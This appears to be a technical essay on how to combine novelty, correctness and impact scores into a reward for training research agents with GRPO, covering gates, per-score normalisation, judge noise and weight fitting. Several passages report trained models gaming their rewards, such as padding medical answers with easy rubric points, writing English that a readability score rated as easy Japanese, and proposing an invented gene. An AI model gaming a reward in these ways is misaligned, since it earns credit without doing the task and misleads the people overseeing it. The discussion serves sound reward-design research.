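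An advantage of the weighted minimum is that it can reach every point on the Pareto front, including those in dents, as *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning* explains for the equivalent problem of minimising the largest cost. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) tested a smoothed variant, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. It mainly penalises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, which is the best achievable score on each component, and a setting controls how smoothly the other shortfalls are blended in. Of the methods tried, it was the most robust when the front had deep dents, but the designer has to know the ideal point. *GraphAllocBench* had to estimate it from the best results so far, and the designer of a research agent's reward would have to do the same.

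The choice between product and minimum matters more in training than in search. A search would keep paper D under either rule. In GRPO, the minimum puts only D above the group average, while the product also gives paper C a positive advantage (0.6, compared with D's 1.2), so the policy would move towards fashionable claims as well.

### Gates and penalties

A gate rules out one kind of trade-off between scores and allows the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum but sets it to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial credit. This is meant to prevent strong results on additional criteria from offsetting failures on essential ones. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by a set of checks for reward hacking, each equal to 0 or 1, so one failed check reduces the reward to zero.

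In the example, the threshold matters as much as any weight. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 admits paper C, which then wins with 0.625. This version of the gate also gives an agent no reward for making its work more correct than the threshold requires. Adding correctness back into the mean helps, but papers A and D then tie at 0.50.

The reward gives the agent no signal for improvement below the threshold. Raising paper C's correctness from 0.40 to 0.49 adds no reward, and a GRPO group in which every paper fails leaves the policy unchanged. An agent that rarely passes at the start of training could therefore take a long time to improve.

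Noise in the correctness score can make a gate reject papers that should pass. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Paper D sits exactly on the threshold, so it passes only half the time and earns 0.25 on average. Paper A always passes in practice and earns 0.275. The gate therefore favours the safe tweak (A) over the balanced paper (D) it was meant to favour.

For these reasons, gates work best for integrity checks and other tests with a reliable yes-or-no answer. A threshold on a judge's overall impression of correctness is much more likely to cause trouble.

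A penalty that grows with the shortfall avoids the dead zone, because each improvement below the threshold still raises the reward. However, the penalty's weight, λ, is hard to set. Paper C's shortfall in correctness is 0.1, and it beats D by 0.125 on the mean of the other two scores, so D scores higher overall only if λ is above 1.25. With λ = 1, C's fashionable claim still scores higher despite the penalty. An agent can always offset the penalty with a large enough gain in the other scores, which a gate would prevent.

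*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a middle route by representing the criteria as a graph of dependencies and adjusting each score for the ones it depends on before adding the results. In research, novelty and impact naturally depend on correctness, since they are worth little if the claim is false. A very simple version would multiply the mean of novelty and impact by correctness. That picks paper A, with 0.26, just ahead of C and D with 0.25, so a softer gate doesn't necessarily favour papers with balanced scores.

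### Whether the balanced paper should win

One could argue that the sum is right to reject D, even though the example is built to make this look like a mistake. A policy that wrote A, B and C equally often would average 0.50, 0.53 and 0.55 on the three scores, slightly better than a policy that always wrote D. A field may gain more from a few papers that are each outstanding in one respect than from many that are mediocre in all three. Highly novel papers are more likely than others to be among the most cited, but also more likely to be among the least cited, and a formula that penalizes any weak score will discourage many of them.

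This is a good argument for a varied set of papers, but a fixed weighted sum won't produce that variety. Under equal weights, paper C always has the highest reward, so training keeps pushing the policy towards papers like it. Producing all three kinds of paper would require different weights for different prompts, or separate policies.

The argument is also much weaker for correctness than for novelty or impact. A paper with little novelty can be a useful replication, and one with little predicted impact may turn out to matter later. A bold paper with a correctness score of 0.25 is probably wrong, and readers have to spend time finding that out. The most defensible design probably lets novelty and impact offset each other but limits how much either can make up for low correctness.

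### Evidence from training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much the way scores are combined can matter in medicine. The study used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer health questions, rewarding it with a weighted sum of many rubric criteria. It then scored the model on criteria of the same kind and on separate physician-written criteria that test whether the answer gets the key decision right.

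| Reward used in training | Rubric coverage | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups that must hold together, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the weighted sum learned to collect easy points. A reminder to stay hydrated can earn as many points as a correct decision about urgency and is far easier to produce. When told that a baby had a fever, the model wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one that the referral not be buried in text.

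The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without changing their wording, so that a group counted only if all of its criteria were met. This recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, while making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. The last row of the table adds failure clauses, which void a whole group if the answer makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care. The group scores are still added together, so passing one group can still partly make up for failing another.

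The derivative of the expected reward shows why grouping helps. Suppose the model satisfies criterion i with probability p_i, independently of the others. Under a sum, raising p_i increases the expected reward at a fixed rate. Under grouping, that rate is multiplied by the probability that the model satisfies every other criterion in the group. Satisfying an easy criterion therefore adds almost nothing if the model is likely to fail the others, while satisfying the last missing criterion earns the credit for the whole group.

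The researchers confirmed this before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Removing the key recommendation lowered both by less than a point, but the drop was 2.2 points once failure clauses were included.

The case for grouping isn't overwhelming. Even the best version left the model far below its untrained score on the physicians' criteria. Asking the judge to score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss, about as much as the groups with failure clauses. For the 4B model, the weighted sum did slightly better than the groups with failure clauses on two science benchmarks (44.7 vs. 43.9 and 62.9 vs. 61.1). Research probably resembles medicine in having a few requirements that nothing else can replace, but nobody has run this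 comparison on a research agent.

### What research systems use

Most published systems combine addition and multiplication. *MatMind* (2026), a model that generates new materials, multiplies a validity gate by a sum of scores for stability, novelty and diversity. Its developers explain that the sum still gives the model something to learn from when one score is zero, while the multipliers filter out duplicates and structures that break the constraints. This resembles the arrangement suggested above, though in materials science a program can check validity directly.

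*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* tests adding a process score to its equally weighted reward, but does not test other weights or formulas.

*COGTRL* multiplies two scores. Its model writes a short rationale, or trace, before each step of a proposed research method, and a judge rates the traces and the steps separately. The total reward is

R = R_step + 0.5 × R_step × σ(R_trace − 0.6) + 0.1 × R_struct

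where R_struct rewards correct formatting. Because the trace score is multiplied by the step score, good reasoning earns little if it leads to a poor method. The separate R_step term gives the model a usable reward early in training, when its traces are still bad.

The developers' threshold of 0.6 is very soft. If trace scores range from 0 to 1, the sigmoid ranges only from 0.35 to 0.60, so for the same steps, a perfect trace receives about 10% more reward than a worthless one, leaving formatting aside.

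They tested the multiplicative term by removing it while keeping the scores for steps, traces and format. This lowered the quality of the methods by an average of 5.4%, or about 2.9 points out of 100, across two small models and two fields. The result supports tying the traces to the steps, though only one threshold and one set of weights were tested. The test didn't cover tying novelty to correctness, because R_step is a plain average of six ratings, so high novelty can still make up for low plausibility or feasibility.

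There are signs that this happened. The developers also had two Claude models rate ideas on a different rubric. Averaged over both judges and both small models, ordinary GRPO training on the step score raised novelty from 38 to 49 and significance from 42 to 65, but lowered feasibility from 55 to 43. Feasibility fell in all four combinations of judge and model, even though it was one of the six ratings in the reward. With the multiplicative reward, it averaged 50. Ambitious methods are harder to carry out, so some of the fall may be an acceptable trade-off, but the designers never explicitly chose how much feasibility to give up.

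In *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery*, the drug-discovery company Owkin describes using five LLM judges with web access to rate each proposed drug target on novelty, scientific rationale, druggability, clinical feasibility and revenue potential. Béal, of Owkin, told R&D World that it is "very rare to have one model that is good at evaluating everything". Owkin says it combines the five scores into one reward but doesn't give the formula.

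Owkin describes a gate that gives a reward of 0 to any idea with an invented gene. In early experiments, the model proposed treating liver cancer by targeting TREG3R, a gene that doesn't exist. The idea had a convincing biological explanation and a high novelty score. The system now looks up every target in gene tables before the judges see it. A gate works well here because the check is exact and takes little compute, and novelty can't make up for a nonexistent gene.

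Even with the gate, after one pass through the training data the model was proposing the same real gene, CXCR4, for every type of cancer. A reward that scores each idea separately doesn't penalize repetition, so Owkin addressed the problem by restoring a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Owkin says it compared several models as judges and found that their scores for novelty and clinical feasibility were noisier than those for druggability and revenue. It reports no comparison of ways to combine the scores. Training raised the average reward on held-out questions from 0.47 to 0.63, above GPT-5's 0.57. Owkin says that all the metrics improved but gives figures only for the combined score, so a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from better science rather than more lucrative targets.

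## Making the chosen weights take effect in training

GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, so a reward component affects training only if its scores vary within the group. With equal coefficients, a score that varies ten times as much as another moves the advantages ten times as far. A component's effective weight, the share of the training signal it actually supplies, can therefore be very different from its stated coefficient.

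### The score that varies most

As an illustration, suppose a designer gives novelty, correctness and impact equal coefficients. Correctness is pass or fail, and half of each group passes, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The novelty judge gives nearly every paper about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the impact scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the three scores are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is 0.25 + 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.2625.

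| Component | Coefficient | Standard deviation in the group | Variance | Share of the variance | Advantage from scoring one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Impact | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Novelty | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1% | 0.10 |

The last column divides each standard deviation by that of the sum, which is 0.51. This designer weighted the three qualities equally but is training almost entirely on correctness. Tripling the coefficient on novelty raises its share only to 8%. Novelty would need a coefficient ten times the original to match correctness.

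*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. The paper also shows that leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as some variants do, doesn't correct the imbalance between rewards, because the imbalance arises when the scores are added and the division rescales every component alike.

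### Normalising each score before adding

The remedy is to put the scores on a common scale first:

1. Within each group, subtract the mean of each score and divide by its standard deviation. For novelty, z_N = (N − mean(N)) / sd(N), and likewise for z_C and z_I.
2. Apply the coefficients and add: T = w_n z_N + w_c z_C + w_i z_I.
3. Normalise across the whole batch of prompts: A = (T − batch mean of T) / batch sd of T.

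In the example, each component now supplies a third of the variance. If the coefficients are unequal, each component's share is proportional to the square of its coefficient, so weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 give shares of 24%, 66% and 11%.

MO-GRPO applies the first step and then adds the results with equal coefficients. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes the coefficients and the third step, which stops the advantages from growing as a designer adds more rewards. It mainly addresses a different problem, which is that GRPO gives two outputs the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, whether one passes one more test than the other or two more. GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the difference is two tests (before the batch step), so a clearer win produces a larger update.

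Neither team tested its method on research. Ichihara and colleagues first used an artificial task with 50 possible actions and three noisy rewards. MO-GRPO learned all three rewards, while GRPO did poorly on those that varied least. They then trained small models to translate from English, rewarding accuracy and readability separately. GRPO raised a Llama model's Japanese readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of the model's output was in English, which the readability formula scored as very easy Japanese. MO-GRPO reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini rated MO-GRPO's translations better than the untrained model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

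GRPO did nearly as well as MO-GRPO once the reward was fixed. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a penalty for using the wrong language reduced these figures to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and GPT-4o-mini's preference rates were then 71.5% and 74.0%, respectively. Much of MO-GRPO's advantage had come from limiting the harm from a flawed readability score.

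Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on three tasks:

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| CodeContests programming problems, DeepSeek-R1 7B, three rewards | Tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
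| | Programs with bugs | 3.9% | 2.5% |

In mathematics, the untrained model had scored 29.8%, so GDPO avoided a loss of accuracy while shortening the answers.

Other groups have found a smaller difference. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO with GRPO on programming, using seven rewards and four sizes of model. Average accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points for three of the sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) found that GDPO did better than GRPO on new tool-calling problems with three rewards, but not with two or four. The closest applications to research are *C-MORAL*, which uses GDPO to optimise molecules, and an image-captioning system from Apple, described in *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026). *BalCapRLa* reports that GDPO did better than GRPO for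 the captioning system, whose rewards are continuous scores from language-model judges, as a research agent's would often be.

### Equal influence is not equal learning

Even after normalisation, the coefficients don't determine what a policy learns, because some scores are easier to raise than others. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length coefficient from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit. The rate clearly rose only when the coefficient was 0.25. Brevity is easy to learn, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the same two rewards, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell at first.

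Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the AIME accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the coefficient then had more predictable effects. In research, sounding original is probably much easier to learn than being right, so rewarding novelty only when the result is correct may work better than any adjustment of the weights.

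### How normalising amplifies noise

Dividing scores by their standard deviation is appropriate when the spread is small only because of how the judge uses the scale, as when it uses only the middle of a ten-point scale. But the spread may also be small because the papers are about equally novel, with most of the variation coming from the judge's inconsistency. Normalising then amplifies that inconsistency until it affects training as much as real differences in novelty would.

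Two papers in the example group have average impact. The first passes the correctness check and scores 0.05 below average on novelty, while the second fails and scores 0.10 above average. Under the plain sum, the first is better, at +0.45 compared with −0.40 relative to the group mean. After normalisation, the first gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the second gets −1 + 2 = +1, so the policy moves towards the incorrect paper because of a 0.15 gap in novelty score.

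Scoring the same outputs twice shows how much of such a gap is noise from the judge. If s₁ and s₂ are the two scores for an output, the variance of the noise is the average of (s₁ − s₂)² / 2 over the outputs. Suppose this is 0.0020 for novelty. The total variance within the group was 0.0025, so about 80% of it is noise, and on average only about 0.03 of the 0.15 gap is real. In the plain sum, this noise made up less than 1% of the reward's variance. After normalisation with equal coefficients, it makes up about 27%.

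Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often noise gives an advantage the wrong sign. If SNR is the variance of the true differences divided by the variance of the noise, and G is the group size, then the probability of the right sign for an output one standard deviation from the mean is

P = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% noise, SNR is 0.25, and in a group of eight the sign is right about 70% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

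Repeating the same prompt can miss most of the noise. Zheng and colleagues wrote 55 reworded versions of each of 60 travel plans without changing the content. Gemini 3 Flash always gave the same score when a prompt was repeated exactly, but its scores across the rewordings had a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points, depending on the kind of plan. The second scoring should therefore use a reworded copy. Rewording won't reveal a bias that affects both scores, such as a tendency to score confident prose higher, so a repeatable novelty score may still be wrong.

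There is some evidence that amplification can make training unstable. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes recommendation models trained on the share of people who had named an item. In a group with only one hit, normalisation gave an item named by one person in 40 the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One such run became unstable after about 850 steps. A different model, trained with a control on the length of its lists, remained stable, and the paper treats the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

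*DVAO* (2026) takes the opposite approach to GDPO and gives more weight to components that vary more, on the grounds that a small spread is likely to be noise. In the example, the pass/fail score would dominate again. Both rules guess from the size of the spread whether it is real, which could be tested directly by scoring the same outputs a second time.

A compromise is to divide each score by a fixed standard deviation, calculated once from a large sample, so that small differences within a group of nearly identical papers stay small. Ichihara and colleagues tried this in translation. The method avoided reward hacking and did almost as well as MO-GRPO, and they concluded that a sensible scale matters more than normalising every group. But learning was unstable when the scale came from data with different statistics, so an agent working in several fields may need a separate scale for each.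 If a score is mostly noise everywhere, a fixed scale won't help, and the score needs a better judge or a lower coefficient.

### Scores that stop varying

If every paper in a group passes the correctness check, that group's advantages depend only on the other components. GDPO sets correctness's contribution to zero. With plain GRPO, the remaining variance in the example is 0.0125, so novelty's share of it rises from 1% to 20%. A paper 0.05 above average on novelty then gets an advantage of 0.45, up from 0.10.

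As the agent's pass rate rises above 50%, it becomes more common for every paper in a group to get the same correctness result. In a group of eight with a pass rate of p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is less than 1% at a pass rate of 50% but 43% at 90%. Effective weights measured at the start of training can therefore be badly out of date later. The probability is also 43% at a pass rate of 10%, but in nearly all of those groups every paper failed, so novelty and impact determine which incorrect paper the policy imitates.

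A score can also keep its influence on training when it has little room left to improve. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce this influence by multiplying each coefficient by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average score as a fraction of the possible range and γ controls the strength of the discount. On mathematics problems, this improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but correctness was the hard objective there, and length and format were easy. For a research agent that already passes 90% of its checks, the same rule with γ = 1 would cut the coefficient on correctness by 90%, and nothing in the method stops the agent from becoming less correct.

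### Correlated scores and gates

Two scores that respond to the same quality count it twice. Suppose novelty and impact have a correlation of 0.8 because both judges reward ambitious claims, while correctness is uncorrelated with either. If all three scores are normalised to unit variance and added with equal coefficients, the variance of the sum is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. Correctness contributes 1/4.6, or 22%, of that variance, and novelty and impact contribute 39% each.

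Correlation isn't always a fault, since a good paper may deserve high scores for several reasons. If the judges are measuring one thing under two names, it is safest to merge the scores or rewrite the prompts. Olaleye and colleagues tested an automatic correction called whitening, which transforms the scores so that they are uncorrelated before applying the coefficients. For two rewards with weights a > b, it gives the second a negative weight if their correlation exceeds

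2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment above that threshold, whitening trained the model to stop using the required answer format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In tool-calling tasks with three or four rewards, whitening combined with batch-level normalisation raised the training reward above GDPO's but didn't improve accuracy on new problems.

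Gates also create strong correlations between reward components. Suppose the designer sets novelty to zero, before normalising, for any paper that fails the correctness check. If half the group fails and the other half has novelty scores around 0.65, the standard deviation of novelty rises from 0.05 to 0.33, and nearly 99% of the variance comes from the gap between passing and failing papers. The novelty component then mostly repeats the correctness signal. In a group where every paper passes, the standard deviation drops back to 0.05, and tiny differences in novelty get their full weight again.

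*ExTra* (2026) avoids both effects by normalising correctness alone and adding the gated novelty bonus b afterwards:

A = (R − mean(R)) / sd(R) + γb

Here R is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and γ is the extra advantage of a maximally novel correct solution over a minimally novel one. The meaning of γ is the same in every group, and the formula never divides novelty by its small spread. If the novelty scores occupy only a narrow part of their range, the designer has to rescale them or choose a larger γ, but does so deliberately.

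### Measuring effective weights before training

Olaleye and colleagues suggest logging the rewards for a few dozen steps to estimate their correlations, though they haven't tested this as a way to screen a reward. A fuller check needs only the starting policy and the scoring code:

1. Choose about 50 prompts and have the policy produce a full group for each, using the same group size as in training.
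2. Score every output on every component, and save the scores before and after any gate.
3. Score a reworded copy of each output, and calculate the noise variance for each component.
4. Compute the advantages exactly as the training code will, but keep each component's contribution separate. If a_k is the contribution of component k and A is the total advantage, its effective weight is Cov(a_k, A) / Var(A). These shares add up to 1, though a component that works against the others can have a negative share.
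5. Multiply each share by the fraction of that component's variance that is noise, to see roughly how much of the signal comes from an inconsistent judge.
6. Repeat step 4 separately for groups in which correctness varies, groups in which every output passes and groups in which every output fails.
7. Calculate the correlations between components, both with and without the gates.
8. Adjust the scales, coefficients or gates, and recompute the shares from the saved scores.

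The last step needs no new experiments, so a designer can compare many versions of the reward with little extra compute. Generating the outputs takes the most compute. If each attempt runs for an hour on one-seventh of a GPU, as in Faraday's training, 50 groups of eight attempts would take about 57 GPU-hours, plus the compute for the judges and any models the agent calls. Since the spreads change as the policy learns, the designer should log the same shares throughout training.

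## Setting the coefficients

Coefficients set an exchange rate between novelty, correctness and impact that few people could state offhand. Designers can infer the rate from reviewers' past judgements, try several sets of weights and compare the results, give less weight to scores that are mostly noise, or set minimum levels and let training adjust the weights. All four procedures assume that the stated weights are the ones that take effect in training.

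### Inferring weights from overall judgements

Reviewers who score a paper on several criteria usually give it an overall score as well. A regression finds the coefficients that best reproduce the overall score S from the component scores:

S ≈ a + b_n N + b_c C + b_i I

If reviewers chose between pairs of papers instead, the designer can fit the probability that they preferred the first paper to the second:

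P = σ(b_n ΔN + b_c ΔC + b_i ΔI)

Each Δ is the first paper's score minus the second's, and σ is the sigmoid function. Pairwise choices help because a harsh reviewer and a lenient one can agree on which paper is better.

Nobody seems to have published such a regression for research reviewers, but a small example is easy to make. Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Research Idea with Dynamic Control*, trained language models to write research ideas. GPT-4 scored nine versions of the system on novelty, feasibility, effectiveness and overall quality. A least-squares fit to the nine sets of averages gives

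overall ≈ 1.0 + 0.49 novelty + 0.09 feasibility + 0.26 effectiveness

One point of novelty raised GPT-4's overall score about as much as five points of feasibility, a rate nobody in the study chose. Nine data points are too few to estimate that rate precisely. The 95% interval for the novelty coefficient runs from about 0.30 to 0.67, while the intervals for feasibility and effectiveness both include zero. Novelty and effectiveness were also correlated at 0.8 across the nine versions, so the fit can't cleanly separate their contributions.

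The main argument for this procedure is that people find it much easier to judge a paper than to say how much one quality is worth in terms of another, and conferences have already collected thousands of these judgements. But the procedure also copies the reviewers' habits. For example, weights fitted to the reviews of untested ideas in Si and colleagues' study would train an agent to ignore feasibility. A reviewer who likes a paper may also raise every score on the form, and then the regression can't be used to identify which quality earned the approval.

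The overall judgement may itself be a poor target for fitting the weights. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind comparison of 26 pairs of ideas, each pairing the version researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting the judge retrieve literature didn't prevent this. The version that was carried out isn't always better, but it has at least been revised in response to evidence. Weights fitted to this judge's choices would often favour ideas that merely read better.

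### Weights hidden in a single score

A designer can skip the components and use a reviewer's overall score as the reward, but that score still contains hidden weights on novelty, correctness and impact.

The best-documented example is the Automated Reviewer, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, built to evaluate papers by their system, The AI Scientist. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini as follows:

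1. The model receives the paper and the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It scores soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10 and a confidence level, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection.
3. It repeats this to produce five independent reviews.
4. A language model in the role of area chair, the person who settles disagreements between reviewers, combines them into one final review.

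The reviewer model generates the overall score separately, and no formula connects it to the three component scores. The components also don't match the qualities a designer wants to reward. Contribution could cover both novelty and impact, and a designer might not want to reward presentation at all. The designer would have to run the reviewer on a few hundred papers and regress its overall scores on the components to find out how much presentation counts.

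Lu and colleagues validated the reviewer against accept-or-reject decisions from another conference, ICLR. For comparison, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the submissions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected papers, so guessing scores 50%.

| Measure | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | Human reviewers |
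|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 45% | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 17% | 17% | 52% |

The earlier papers and their decisions may have been in the model's training data, so the 2025 column is the fairer test. Balanced accuracy there matches the human figure, but the errors differ. Each human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, while the Automated Reviewer would accept about half of the papers that the conference rejected. The comparison is only approximate because, as Lu and colleagues point out, the two conferences had different submissions.

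Leniency alone does little harm in GRPO, but it matters when a pipeline keeps every paper the reviewer accepts. A larger problem is that these tests cover only the reviewer's accept-or-reject decision, not the 1-to-10 score that would serve as the reward. They also don't show how well the reviewer ranks eight papers written by one agent for the same prompt.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an earlier version of the reviewer that used GPT-4o and reached 70% accuracy on 500 ICLR papers, compared with 73% for humans. Combining five reviews did not make that version more accurate, but it can reduce the variance of the scores, which is useful in training.

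### Sweeping the weights

In a sweep, the designer trains or runs the agent under several sets of weights, measures each component of the results, and checks how much the other components fall when one improves. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance how much of one component to give up for another, and can read papers from each setting before choosing.

Li and colleagues' 2024 study is an early example, although it varied controls on a finished model rather than the weights of a reward. They trained LLaMA 2 with separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. For each quality, they also trained a matrix W that changes the output M of a layer in the network:

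M′ = M + εWM

The number ε is the strength of the control. Li and colleagues kept it at 1 throughout training and raised it for novelty only when the model was generating ideas. GPT-4 then scored the results.

| Strength of the novelty control | Novelty | Feasibility | Feasibility lost per point of novelty gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.1 | – |
| 2 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
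| 4 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 1.3 |

A designer who values novelty and feasibility equally would set the control to 1 or 2, because later steps lose more feasibility than they gain in novelty. GPT-4's own overall scores imply that one point of novelty is worth about five of feasibility. At that rate every step is worthwhile, and the control should go to 4 or higher. The sweep shows how much feasibility is lost for each gain in novelty, but the designer still has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss.

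These trade-off estimates are rough. Another results table in the study gives feasibility as 5.9 for what appears to be the first setting, so differences of 0.2 may be noise. Retraining with a higher weight on novelty could also give a different curve from steering a finished model, because the policy could learn to produce ideas that are both novel and feasible.

Li and colleagues' check of GPT-4's scores against expert ratings is weak, and doesn't show that GPT-4 and the experts agree about individual ideas. Fifteen experts rated ideas from three versions of the system, and the paper reports correlations with GPT-4 of 0.995 for novelty, 0.972 for feasibility and 0.839 for effectiveness. The three versions' average scores reproduce these figures to within rounding, so the correlations appear to rest on three data points. Two judges whose scores were unrelated would rank three versions in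 the same order one time in six.

The study also tried using a small network to vary the strengths of the controls from sentence to sentence within an idea, so that the method could emphasise novelty and the experiment plan could emphasise feasibility. GPT-4's average overall score was 6.2 with this approach and 5.9 with all the controls fixed at 1. The gain is small, but different parts of a research proposal may well need different weights.

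Sweeping the reward itself takes far more compute. If three weights must add up to 1 and each is a positive multiple of 0.1, there are 36 combinations, each requiring a training run. A designer can instead rescore saved outputs under all 36, which takes almost no compute but only shows which existing papers would score highest. No sweep over a weighted sum will find a balanced paper that lies in a dent in the Pareto front. If the judges that supply the reward also measure the results of the sweep, the trade-off curve will include whatever the policy gained by exploiting them. A separate judge, or a sample of human ratings, measures the trade-off more accurately.

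### Discounting unreliable scores

The third procedure starts from how much the designer values each quality and lowers the coefficient if the score is noisy. Suppose that a judge's score is s = t + e, where t is the true quality and e is an error unrelated to it, both measured from their averages. Let τ² be the variance of t and σ² the variance of e. If the designer estimates t by multiplying the score by some number b, the expected squared error is

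E[(t − bs)²] = (1 − b)²τ² + b²σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives −2(1 − b)τ² + 2bσ² = 0, so the best multiplier is

b = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

A score's reliability, b, is the share of its variance that reflects real differences. If the components are independent and the designer values a unit of true quality at v, the score's coefficient should be v × b.

In this illustrative case, the designer values all three qualities equally, and each has a true variance of 1:

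| Component | Error variance | Coefficient | Coefficient if the code first divides each score by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.25 | 1 / 1.25 = 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Novelty | 1 | 1 / 2 = 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 | 0.50 |

A paper that scores two points above average on impact is probably only half a point better than average, so the reward adds only half a point for it. The last column is for training methods such as GDPO that normalise every score. Normalising already shrinks a noisy score, because the noise adds to its standard deviation, so the coefficient needs to discount it less.

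This procedure is explicit and takes little effort. It also lets designers estimate the value of better measurement. For example, averaging four independent impact scores would cut the error variance from 3 to 0.75 and raise the coefficient from 0.25 to 0.57.

The error is hard to estimate. Scoring reworded copies misses any consistent bias, so the designer needs a better measurement to compare with, such as ratings made after the experiment. In Si and colleagues' studies, early and late novelty ratings had a near-zero correlation, which would put the coefficient on an early novelty rating close to zero. A designer who has regressed human overall scores on an automated judge's component scores should not apply the discount again, because least squares has already shrunk the coefficients on the noisy components.

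The simple formula also fails when the qualities are correlated. Suppose only correctness and impact count, with the same errors as before, and their true values have a correlation of 0.5. The best coefficients are then 1.11 for correctness and 0.24 for impact. Correctness gets more than its full value because a high correctness score is also evidence of impact. These coefficients work well for choosing among existing papers, but they become risky if training changes the correlation.

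### When tasks compete for effort

A reliability discount assumes the papers stay the same whatever the weights are, but an agent in training changes its work in response to the weights. Economists have studied the equivalent problem in wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill whatever the test measured. A fixed wage might produce better teaching, even though test scores measure basic skills well.

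In their model, an employer benefits from several kinds of effort but sees only a noisy measure of each. The wage is a fixed sum plus a coefficient, α, times each measure. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best coefficient for task i is

α_i = B_i / (1 + r C_ii σ_i²)

B_i is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the task, σ_i² is the variance of the measurement error, r is the worker's risk aversion, and C_ii is how quickly extra effort on the task becomes more burdensome for the worker. As with the reliability discount, a noisier measure gets a smaller coefficient.

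The result changes when effort on one task makes effort on another more costly, as it does when both take up the same working day. Suppose the employer measures task 1 perfectly and can't measure task 2 at all. The best coefficient on task 1 is then

α_1 = B_1 − B_2 × C_12 / C_22

where C_12 is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. If the tasks are equally valuable and C_12 is half of C_22, the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5, although nothing is wrong with the measurement of task 1. As C_12 approaches C_22, the coefficient approaches zero, which amounts to a fixed wage.

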